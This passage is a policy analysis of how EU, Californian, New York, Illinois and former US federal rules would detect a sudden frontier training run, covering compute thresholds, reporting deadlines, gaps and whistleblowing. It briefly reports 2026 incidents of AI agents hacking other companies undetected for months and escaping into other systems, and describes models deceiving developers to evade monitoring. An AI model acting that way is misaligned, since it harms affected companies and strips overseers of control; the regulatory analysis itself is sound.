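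A developer may contest the classification when it sends the notice, by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It would usually argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast test results. The Commission also strongly advises it to include details such as the number of parameters and the training techniques. Safety measures do not support the developer's case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that none exists. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and the Commission must give the developer a hearing before rejecting them.

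The Commission would compare the model with the best ones at the time, and it also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A start-up with a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case each year. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the stricter class, but the developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A developer that contests also gives officials much more information than one that only notifies, including a forecast of an unfinished model's capabilities.

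### Counting the compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which covers more than the main training run. The European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other work that directly changes the parameters | Yes |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private, including samples it discards | Yes |
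| Earlier training of parameters that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |

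If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same logic should cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, although the guidelines do not mention them by name. In distillation, the developer must count the compute the larger model uses to generate its answers, if those answers stay private, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

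Leaving out experiments is reasonable, since they may produce only a lesson for the researchers. But it means that much of a laboratory's research computing is never counted. If a laboratory stops its experiments and uses their chips to train one model, it must start counting the computing done on those chips.

Developers may choose how to estimate compute. The guidelines describe two methods, the hardware and model formulas from the first section. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a model at the threshold would need about fifteen times as many chip-hours. All operations count equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

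The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. An error of that size matters little for a run far above the threshold, but a developer who honestly expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP could finish above the 10^25 threshold. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Officials still rely on the developer's good faith, because they receive the result of the calculation and have no routine access to the machine records behind it.

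### Training that comes later

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats everything the same developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model. The developer must keep assessing risks throughout that lifecycle. But the guidelines do not provide for a second notice when the developer further trains a model it has already reported, so later reinforcement learning can go unreported.

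The EU's Code of Practice may partly fill this gap. It is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's published answers on enforcement. Pistillo (2025) quotes a passage that commits signatories to describing, at a high level, how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months (*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research). Such a description could warn officials of a planned campaign of reinforcement learning, but it would not include a plan that managers made last week in response to a competitor.

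Under the guidelines' rough test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new model is too, and the company must notify the Commission. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold. 100,000 chips can perform that much computation in about 23 hours.

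The fraction allows a lot of additional training when the original model is very large. A company that downloads an open model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP could add almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six days of computing on 100,000 chips, and remain below the limit. That added training alone is nearly twice the amount that would bring a new model under Article 51. The Commission chose a fraction to treat large and small models equally, because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model. It also expects a model to change significantly at about that level. Evidence on later training collected by Heim and Koessler suggests that large changes can happen with much less compute.

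### If no notice arrives

If a developer fails to report a model that it should have reported and the Commission learns of it, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk. The developer's duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The panel's members met in Brussels on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No qualified alert is publicly known.

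Both routes require somebody to know about the model. Employees are the most likely source during a sudden run, and the AI Office now has a confidential channel for them, the Whistleblower Tool. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes this tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Such a company might notice that a developer had released an unreported model, but would probably not know about one still in training.

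Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had much stronger powers to follow up a suspicion. Officials can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). They can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The guidelines' list of powers does not expressly include halting a training run, although the Commission might try to frame such an order as a measure to reduce risk.

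Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. For a company without sales, the maximum would be €15 million, roughly the cost of renting the chips for a single run at the threshold. A fine also comes late, because under a procedural regulation the European Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The regulation still allows officials to investigate and request measures before they open formal proceedings.

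Requests for information are the quickest of these tools. The AI Office sent its first formal ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative before then, but officials seem to have been less satisfied. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex in March, quotes an official as saying larger providers had hesitated to share information, even where the Act required it.

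An official has to know what to ask, and about which company. Weekly requests to every large laboratory would find most sudden runs, but nothing suggests that the AI Office plans to send them. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect.

Officials also have few ways to check the answers. In November 2026, two members of the European Parliament and several civil society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

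### Notifications so far and the review of the threshold

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026, it appeared not to have published a list or the number of notifications it had received. It has set up a mailbox for notifications and confirmed that developers have been giving it information since 2025, so it has presumably received some notifications.

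Other figures give only a rough idea of the number. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions in August, which suggests that the AI Office has its own list. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but these included providers of ordinary general-purpose models. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so even a complete set of notices might leave out some of those models.

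A public list would help with detection because researchers could compare it with their own estimates and ask why a model was missing. Competitors could do the same with better information. The list would help mainly with released models, since outsiders couldn't tell that a model they had never heard of was missing.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models would pass the threshold within months, but that the Commission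 had not committed to one. In the spring, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review". No decision seems to have followed.

Raising the threshold would remove the notification duty for models between the old figure and the new one. If the new threshold were 10^26 FLOP, these would probably include most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The Commission could still designate such models individually, but it would have to rely on the criteria it has chosen not to work on this year. Developers would still have to give notice of the largest runs just as early, because the duty depends on their estimate of the final total compute.

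### Models that never reach the market

The rule's largest weakness is that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that a company trains only for its own use.

The narrow reading, which Huxiu's commentary sets out, combines three definitions. The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On this reading, there is no general-purpose AI model and no provider until a model is placed on the market, so nobody has a duty to notify before then.

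A company that intends to sell its model in Europe still cannot wait until launch to notify the European Commission. Article 52 starts the two-week period when the developer learns that the model will meet the condition, and recital 112 implies that this can happen before training ends. Those words would have almost no effect if no duty could exist before the model went on sale. The Commission looks at what the developer intends. When the rules came into force, it expected notices from companies that were training a systemic-risk model, or planning to, "with a view to placing the model on the market".

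Even if a developer does not plan to sell a model, the Commission treats some internal use as equivalent to a sale. This applies when the model is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot could reasonably count as essential. A model that researchers use only to design the next model is harder to classify. Recital 97 excludes purely internal processes with no consequences for third parties or individual rights, according to a summary by SAIG, a website on the Act's obligations.

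Pistillo argues for a broader reading. The Act also covers AI systems, meaning finished tools that may contain a model, and it applies when a company puts a system into service. The Act defines this to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a laboratory that gives its staff in Dublin an internal assistant has arguably put a system into service there. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models follow. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act because it stays in-house.

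Two exceptions limit this argument. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo concludes that the Act covers internal deployment unless scientific research is its sole purpose. A laboratory whose unreleased model also helps its lawyers or sales staff could hardly rely on the first exception. A laboratory that used the model only for AI research might be able to, although it is debatable whether commercial work on the next product is "scientific" research.

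The broad reading also has a timing problem, because Pistillo puts the work before internal deployment outside the Act. If that also holds for notification, the duty would begin only when staff start to use the model, leaving no warning time. A regulator could reply that Article 52 applies as soon as a company knows the condition will be met, and that a company planning internal use knows this during training. This reasonably extends the Commission's approach to models intended for sale, but it is not explicit in the guidelines.

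The difference can amount to months. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Because OpenAI meant to sell the model, the Commission's present interpretation would have required a notice during training or earlier. If OpenAI had meant to keep it for its own researchers in California, the narrow reading would not have required a notice. Under the broad reading, the duty to notify would have depended on who used the model or its output in Europe, and for what.

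The Commission's inquiries into the 2026 agent break-ins may clarify how far the research exemption reaches. Lawyers argued in October that the exemption puts internal testing outside the Act (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Those cases concern models that had already escaped into other companies' systems, so a decision might not settle whether the developer owed a notice before training.

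Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, the duty to notify depends largely on a company's intentions, which can change and which outsiders can rarely prove. A laboratory may train a model for internal research, find that it is better than expected and decide to sell it. Under the Commission's approach, the duty would then arise no later than that decision, when the model was already in use.

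## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and New York and Illinois adopted much of California's wording.

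None of these state laws requires a developer to tell the state that it has started or is about to start a training run. California's law does have one advantage over the European rule, because its definitions depend on what a company trains, not on whether it sells the result. They therefore clearly cover a model that the company never releases.

### Who counts as a frontier developer in California

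The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Computing operations from later training also count, but the statute does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer near the threshold must work out whether to include them.

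A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or "intends to use" that much compute. Because intention counts, a start-up whose first run is planned at 2 × 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer on the day training begins, before the run passes the threshold, but not while it is still only planning the run.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory inside a rich group therefore counts as large, but a new independent company with no sales does not.

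Most of the reporting duties, and the fines, fall on large developers. Under the penalty clause in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the full Act, the state's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. The clause sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to report.

### What California receives, and when

The main recipient is the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without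 meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

| Duty | Who has it | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Qualifying as a large frontier developer | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public | Before or at release |
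| Summary of risk assessments from internal use | Large frontier developers | The calendar | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Urgent incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

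The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It need not reveal plans for particular training runs. But a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so a promise to test every model at set points during training would be enforceable. The developer can still withdraw the promise, and then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. In that time, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^26 FLOP.

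The transparency report comes too late to give any warning. It must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. It does not have to include the most useful figures, which are the training compute and the dates of the run. A developer that greatly strengthens an existing model with reinforcement learning has to publish a new report only if the model is "substantially modified", and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides that.

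Of these documents, the quarterly summary is the most relevant to a sudden run, because a large developer has to send it even if the model never goes on sale. Suppose a developer sends a summary on 1 March and starts a run the next day on 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the run reaches 10^26 FLOP on 31 March, and staff can begin using the model in April. The next summary is due on 1 June, two months after the run ends. With a million H100-equivalents, the run would finish in mid-March even at 10% utilisation, eleven weeks before the summary is due.

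The developer may also choose a slower schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the office in writing. The developer must summarise "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so the summary could omit a model that has not yet been assessed. The summary need not state how much compute the model took or how many chips the developer moved to train it. The office must keep the summaries confidential, so researchers cannot compare them with their own estimates. The Act expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it does not list these summaries among the documents they may share.

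An incident report could reveal an unknown model by accident. Most types of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception could happen during training or internal use, though state officials did not treat the July 2026 break-in as reportable.

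The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, refers to AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, in some instances "undetected for months".

### Duties that California dropped

In 2024, California came closer to regulating the start of training with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before training a covered model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also provided for annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and fines of up to 10% of the compute cost for a first violation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million at two dollars per chip-hour, that maximum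 would have been about $14 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes they made to meet opponents' objections. They deleted independent audits that would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, and raised the revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced the duty to publish risk assessments of internally used models with the confidential summaries.

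### New York's registration duty

The final version of New York's RAISE Act dates from 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the reference to intended compute.

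An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models that passed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers were wise to drop the cost condition, because a run at the compute threshold costs only about 40% more than $100 million, and a modest fall in prices would have exempted it.

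Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did. The reasonable-belief standard prevents a company from delaying the deadline with a long internal inquiry. As in California, developers must also submit quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies.

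The largest difference is that New York requires registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners.

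Registration is the closest any of the three laws comes to a duty before training, since a company may not develop a frontier model without it. But registration applies to the developer, so a registered developer can start another run of any size without filing anything new. The office must publish the list of registered developers, which will include some of the companies able to carry out a sudden run but will not show whether any of them has started one.

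The office could make registration more useful by asking for planned training runs or the size of each developer's fleet, since it decides what the statement must contain and has rulemaking power. A developer would probably object that this goes beyond what the legislature meant by a registration form. Even if the rule survived, the penalty for ignoring it would be small. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a fine of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or to correct false information, which comes to $29,000 over a 29-day run.

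The law also applies only to developers who make their models available in New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Every leading laboratory sells there, but a company that trains its first model elsewhere for purely internal use could fall outside the law. Companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, so a cloud provider has no duty to report a customer's run. The Act's definition of a "person" includes only private parties, so it excludes government laboratories.

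### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements and all frontier developers must report incidents, according to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments. The local radio station Rewind 93.5 reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that the statements give primary contacts and places of business.

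The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines a frontier developer as California does, except that it omits the words about intended compute. It covers a person who trains a frontier model, or "initiates the training" of one, with enough computing power to meet the definition. A company on its first large run could therefore argue that it has no frontier model, and so no duties, until it has passed 10^26 operations. The state could answer that this reading would leave the reference to initiating training without a purpose. The dispute would matter only for newcomers, since the leading laboratories may already have models above the threshold.

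| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Intended compute counts | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Another schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer's choice, if reasonable | Needs the office's agreement | Needs the agency's agreement |
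| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Notice that a run has started | No | No | No |

The annual audit is the first routine check in any of these laws on what a developer reports about itself. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read this on the developer's premises and take no copies.

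Auditors check whether the developer has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. To judge whether the summaries were complete, an auditor could reasonably ask for a list of every model in internal use and records of how the developer trained each one. A sudden run would then appear in the auditor's working papers. But the auditor's report only has to describe the developer's compliance and internal controls, so it might not mention a run that broke no rule.

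The audit would also come late. If an auditor delivers a report in December 2028, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General. Officials might not read about a February 2028 run until January 2029. The prospect of an audit may still make developers more careful about their quarterly summaries, because an audit could reveal, within a year, an omission that nobody would otherwise notice.

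### Employees as a source

The authorities could learn of a sudden run much sooner from an employee than from any of these documents. Engineers know within hours that the company has stopped their experiments and given the chips to another project. California's law protects some of the people who might speak, but its protection is strongest for reports of a danger or a violation.

The special protection applies to a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would usually qualify, but an engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster probably would not. The legislature removed contractors from the bill. Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial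 danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

A sudden run may involve neither a violation nor a specific danger. The Act does not require notice of a run, so a company that keeps one secret has broken no rule. To show a specific danger, the employee would need some evidence of what the unfinished model can do, which may not exist until late in training. The employee has a stronger case if the company has ignored its own framework, for example by skipping a promised test, because that is a violation. The content of the frameworks therefore affects how early an employee can safely report a run.

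Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, so it too fails to cover an employee who knows only that a run has begun.

SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong remedies. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal or other retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

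Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The person who reports receives a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports each quarter. This schedule is too slow for a training run of a few weeks, and the reports do not go to the state. The Attorney General's hotline is faster because an employee can call it on the first day of the run. The Attorney General must refer the call to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, but SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on the call. Anonymity may also be hard to keep if only a few dozen people knew about the run.

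Illinois's law defines covered employees similarly and provides for confidential reports from them. None of the ten sections in New York's Act deals specifically with whistleblowers.

### How far the state can check

The argument for a disclosure law is that officials know too little about frontier AI to write good technical rules, and that companies should at least have to keep their public promises. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into obligations that others can evaluate, monitor and enforce. The legislature found that the main developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good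 faith.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to implement SB 53, defends this approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies say.

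The study concludes that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Officials must still decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. Sorting that information depends partly on having competent staff to read reports promptly. One of the study's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, which suggests that government and AI companies compete for people with these skills.

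Singer and colleagues also say that California must respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may greatly speed up progress. A company can use a model internally to help build its successor without releasing it, and so without publishing a transparency report. Until something went wrong or an employee spoke up, the state would depend on the confidential summaries and the company's judgement of what to include in them.

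SB 53 gives officials few ways to test that judgement. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act does not let it inspect a data centre, demand records of chip use, or question engineers. The Assembly committee called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, still opposed it, while Anthropic supported it.

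The law relies on the developer's word, as critics object, but stronger checks on honesty would not by themselves reveal a sudden run. A developer can comply fully and truthfully and still leave the state unaware of the run until the next quarterly summary. Detecting a run in time would require a new duty, either to give notice of it or to let someone monitor it as it happens.

California law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether anyone else can verify this. A definition based on cluster size would do better on both points than one based on training compute.

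### Proposals for supervision during training

California has begun to build the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework to certify independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) announced an order setting faster timetables for both. The order requires the state to publish the criteria for the independent organisations by May 2027. It also calls for advice on placing such organisations inside the laboratories and on having them verify what developers file with the state.

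*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which go further. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards itself, and it could limit recursive self-improvement and order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. An independent tester who took part from the start of training would know about a sudden run almost at once. Whether the state also found out would depend on the tester's duty to report, which lawmakers would still have to write.

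These proposals are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that it is not too late for policy, but reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. If it happens that soon, even a law passed quickly would have only months to take effect beforehand.

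In December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow development and manage its risks. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories could devote to recursive self-improvement, and the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the laboratories would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

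To enforce such a limit, the state would need regular figures on how each laboratory divides its chips, and no state now receives them. Those figures might show a large reassignment of chips, but whether an ordinary pretraining run counted towards the limit would depend on the definition of recursive self-improvement. Even with monthly reports, a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could start and finish a run between two reports. Compute holders other than the five laboratories would not have to report at all.

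## The rescinded US federal reporting rule and what stands in its place

The federal government came closer than any state to collecting the information officials would need to detect a sudden large training run. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports on very large computing clusters and on very large training runs, including planned ones. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before regular reporting had begun. Federal officials now depend mainly on developers' cooperation, though Congress is considering bills that would make some of that cooperation mandatory.

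### The order and the Defense Production Act

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence. The Act allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Wilful refusal is a crime that can carry a year in prison. California's SB 53 gives the officials who administer it no comparable powers.

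The order called for two kinds of report. The first was from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broad model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. These companies had to describe their current and planned training, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The second was from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and computing power, regardless of how they planned to use it.

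The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, started with a mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register (2024) for a permanent system of quarterly reports. It justified the reports on the grounds that the defence industry would want to build these models into military equipment, so the government had to know how many companies could supply them, whether the models were reliable, and how well their developers protected them from hackers.

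### The two triggers

A company would have had to report if it conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it acquired or built a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Both triggers were adapted from the order's interim definitions.

| | Interim definition in the 2023 order | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
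|---|---|---|
| Training | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, in a separate survey |
| Peak speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network links | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
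| Location of the machines | A single data centre | No condition |

A peak of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 50,000 at 8-bit precision. The draft did not specify the precision. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit needs 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the cluster trigger roughly covered the clusters that could complete a reportable run within a month.

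Dropping the single-data-centre condition was an improvement, because developers increasingly train across several buildings. Raising the required network speed weakened the rule, because many clusters from the generation before the H100 have links of 200 gigabits per second, which met the order's definition but not the draft's. An owner could also have stayed below the limit by joining its sites with slower links. Four sites linked this way, with 40,000 H100s each, would not have counted as a large cluster, yet together they could carry out reinforcement learning, which depends less on the network. At 40% utilisation they could add 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training to an existing model in 16 days. Since the draft seems to have counted each run separately, that might have met neither trigger.

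Counting runs separately also had an advantage. The federal draft would have required a notice for each new run above 10^26 FLOP, whereas under the state laws a company that has already qualified as a frontier developer can start another run without telling anyone.

The cluster trigger was the more valuable of the two for detecting a sudden run. A company had to report a cluster it planned to acquire within six months. Large sites take more than a year to build, so the bureau would normally have learned of a new cluster before its owner could train on it. The duty applied regardless of revenue and also covered universities, nonprofits and new companies, so it would have produced a list of American compute holders that no authority has today.

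The list would have had gaps. The operative text referred to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so an owner whose machines were already running might have argued that it had nothing to report. However, the bureau's introduction to the draft shows that it meant to include such owners. The order had also required companies to report the location and computing power of each cluster, but neither is among the draft's topics for follow-up questions. The bureau could still have asked about them, because those topics were not exhaustive.

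### Quarterly reports and the time between them

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and individuals in the United States. It probably would not have covered a subsidiary incorporated abroad. A separate 2024 proposal on cloud providers, also based partly on the order, dealt with foreign customers who rent American chips.

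Notices would have been due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each identifying the reportable activities the company planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that sent an incomplete notice or answer would have had 14 days to correct it, and seven days to answer any request for clarification unless the bureau granted more time. The draft set no deadline for the bureau to send its questions.

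After reporting once, a company had to keep writing to the bureau, even when it had nothing to report, until it had gone seven consecutive quarters without a reportable activity. These negative reports would have helped a little with detection, because a company that wanted to hide a planned run would have had to make a false statement to the federal government, which is a crime, rather than just stay silent.

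This schedule suited runs planned well ahead. If a company decided in March to start training in September, the bureau would have known by 15 April, giving it about five months' notice, which no US authority gets now.

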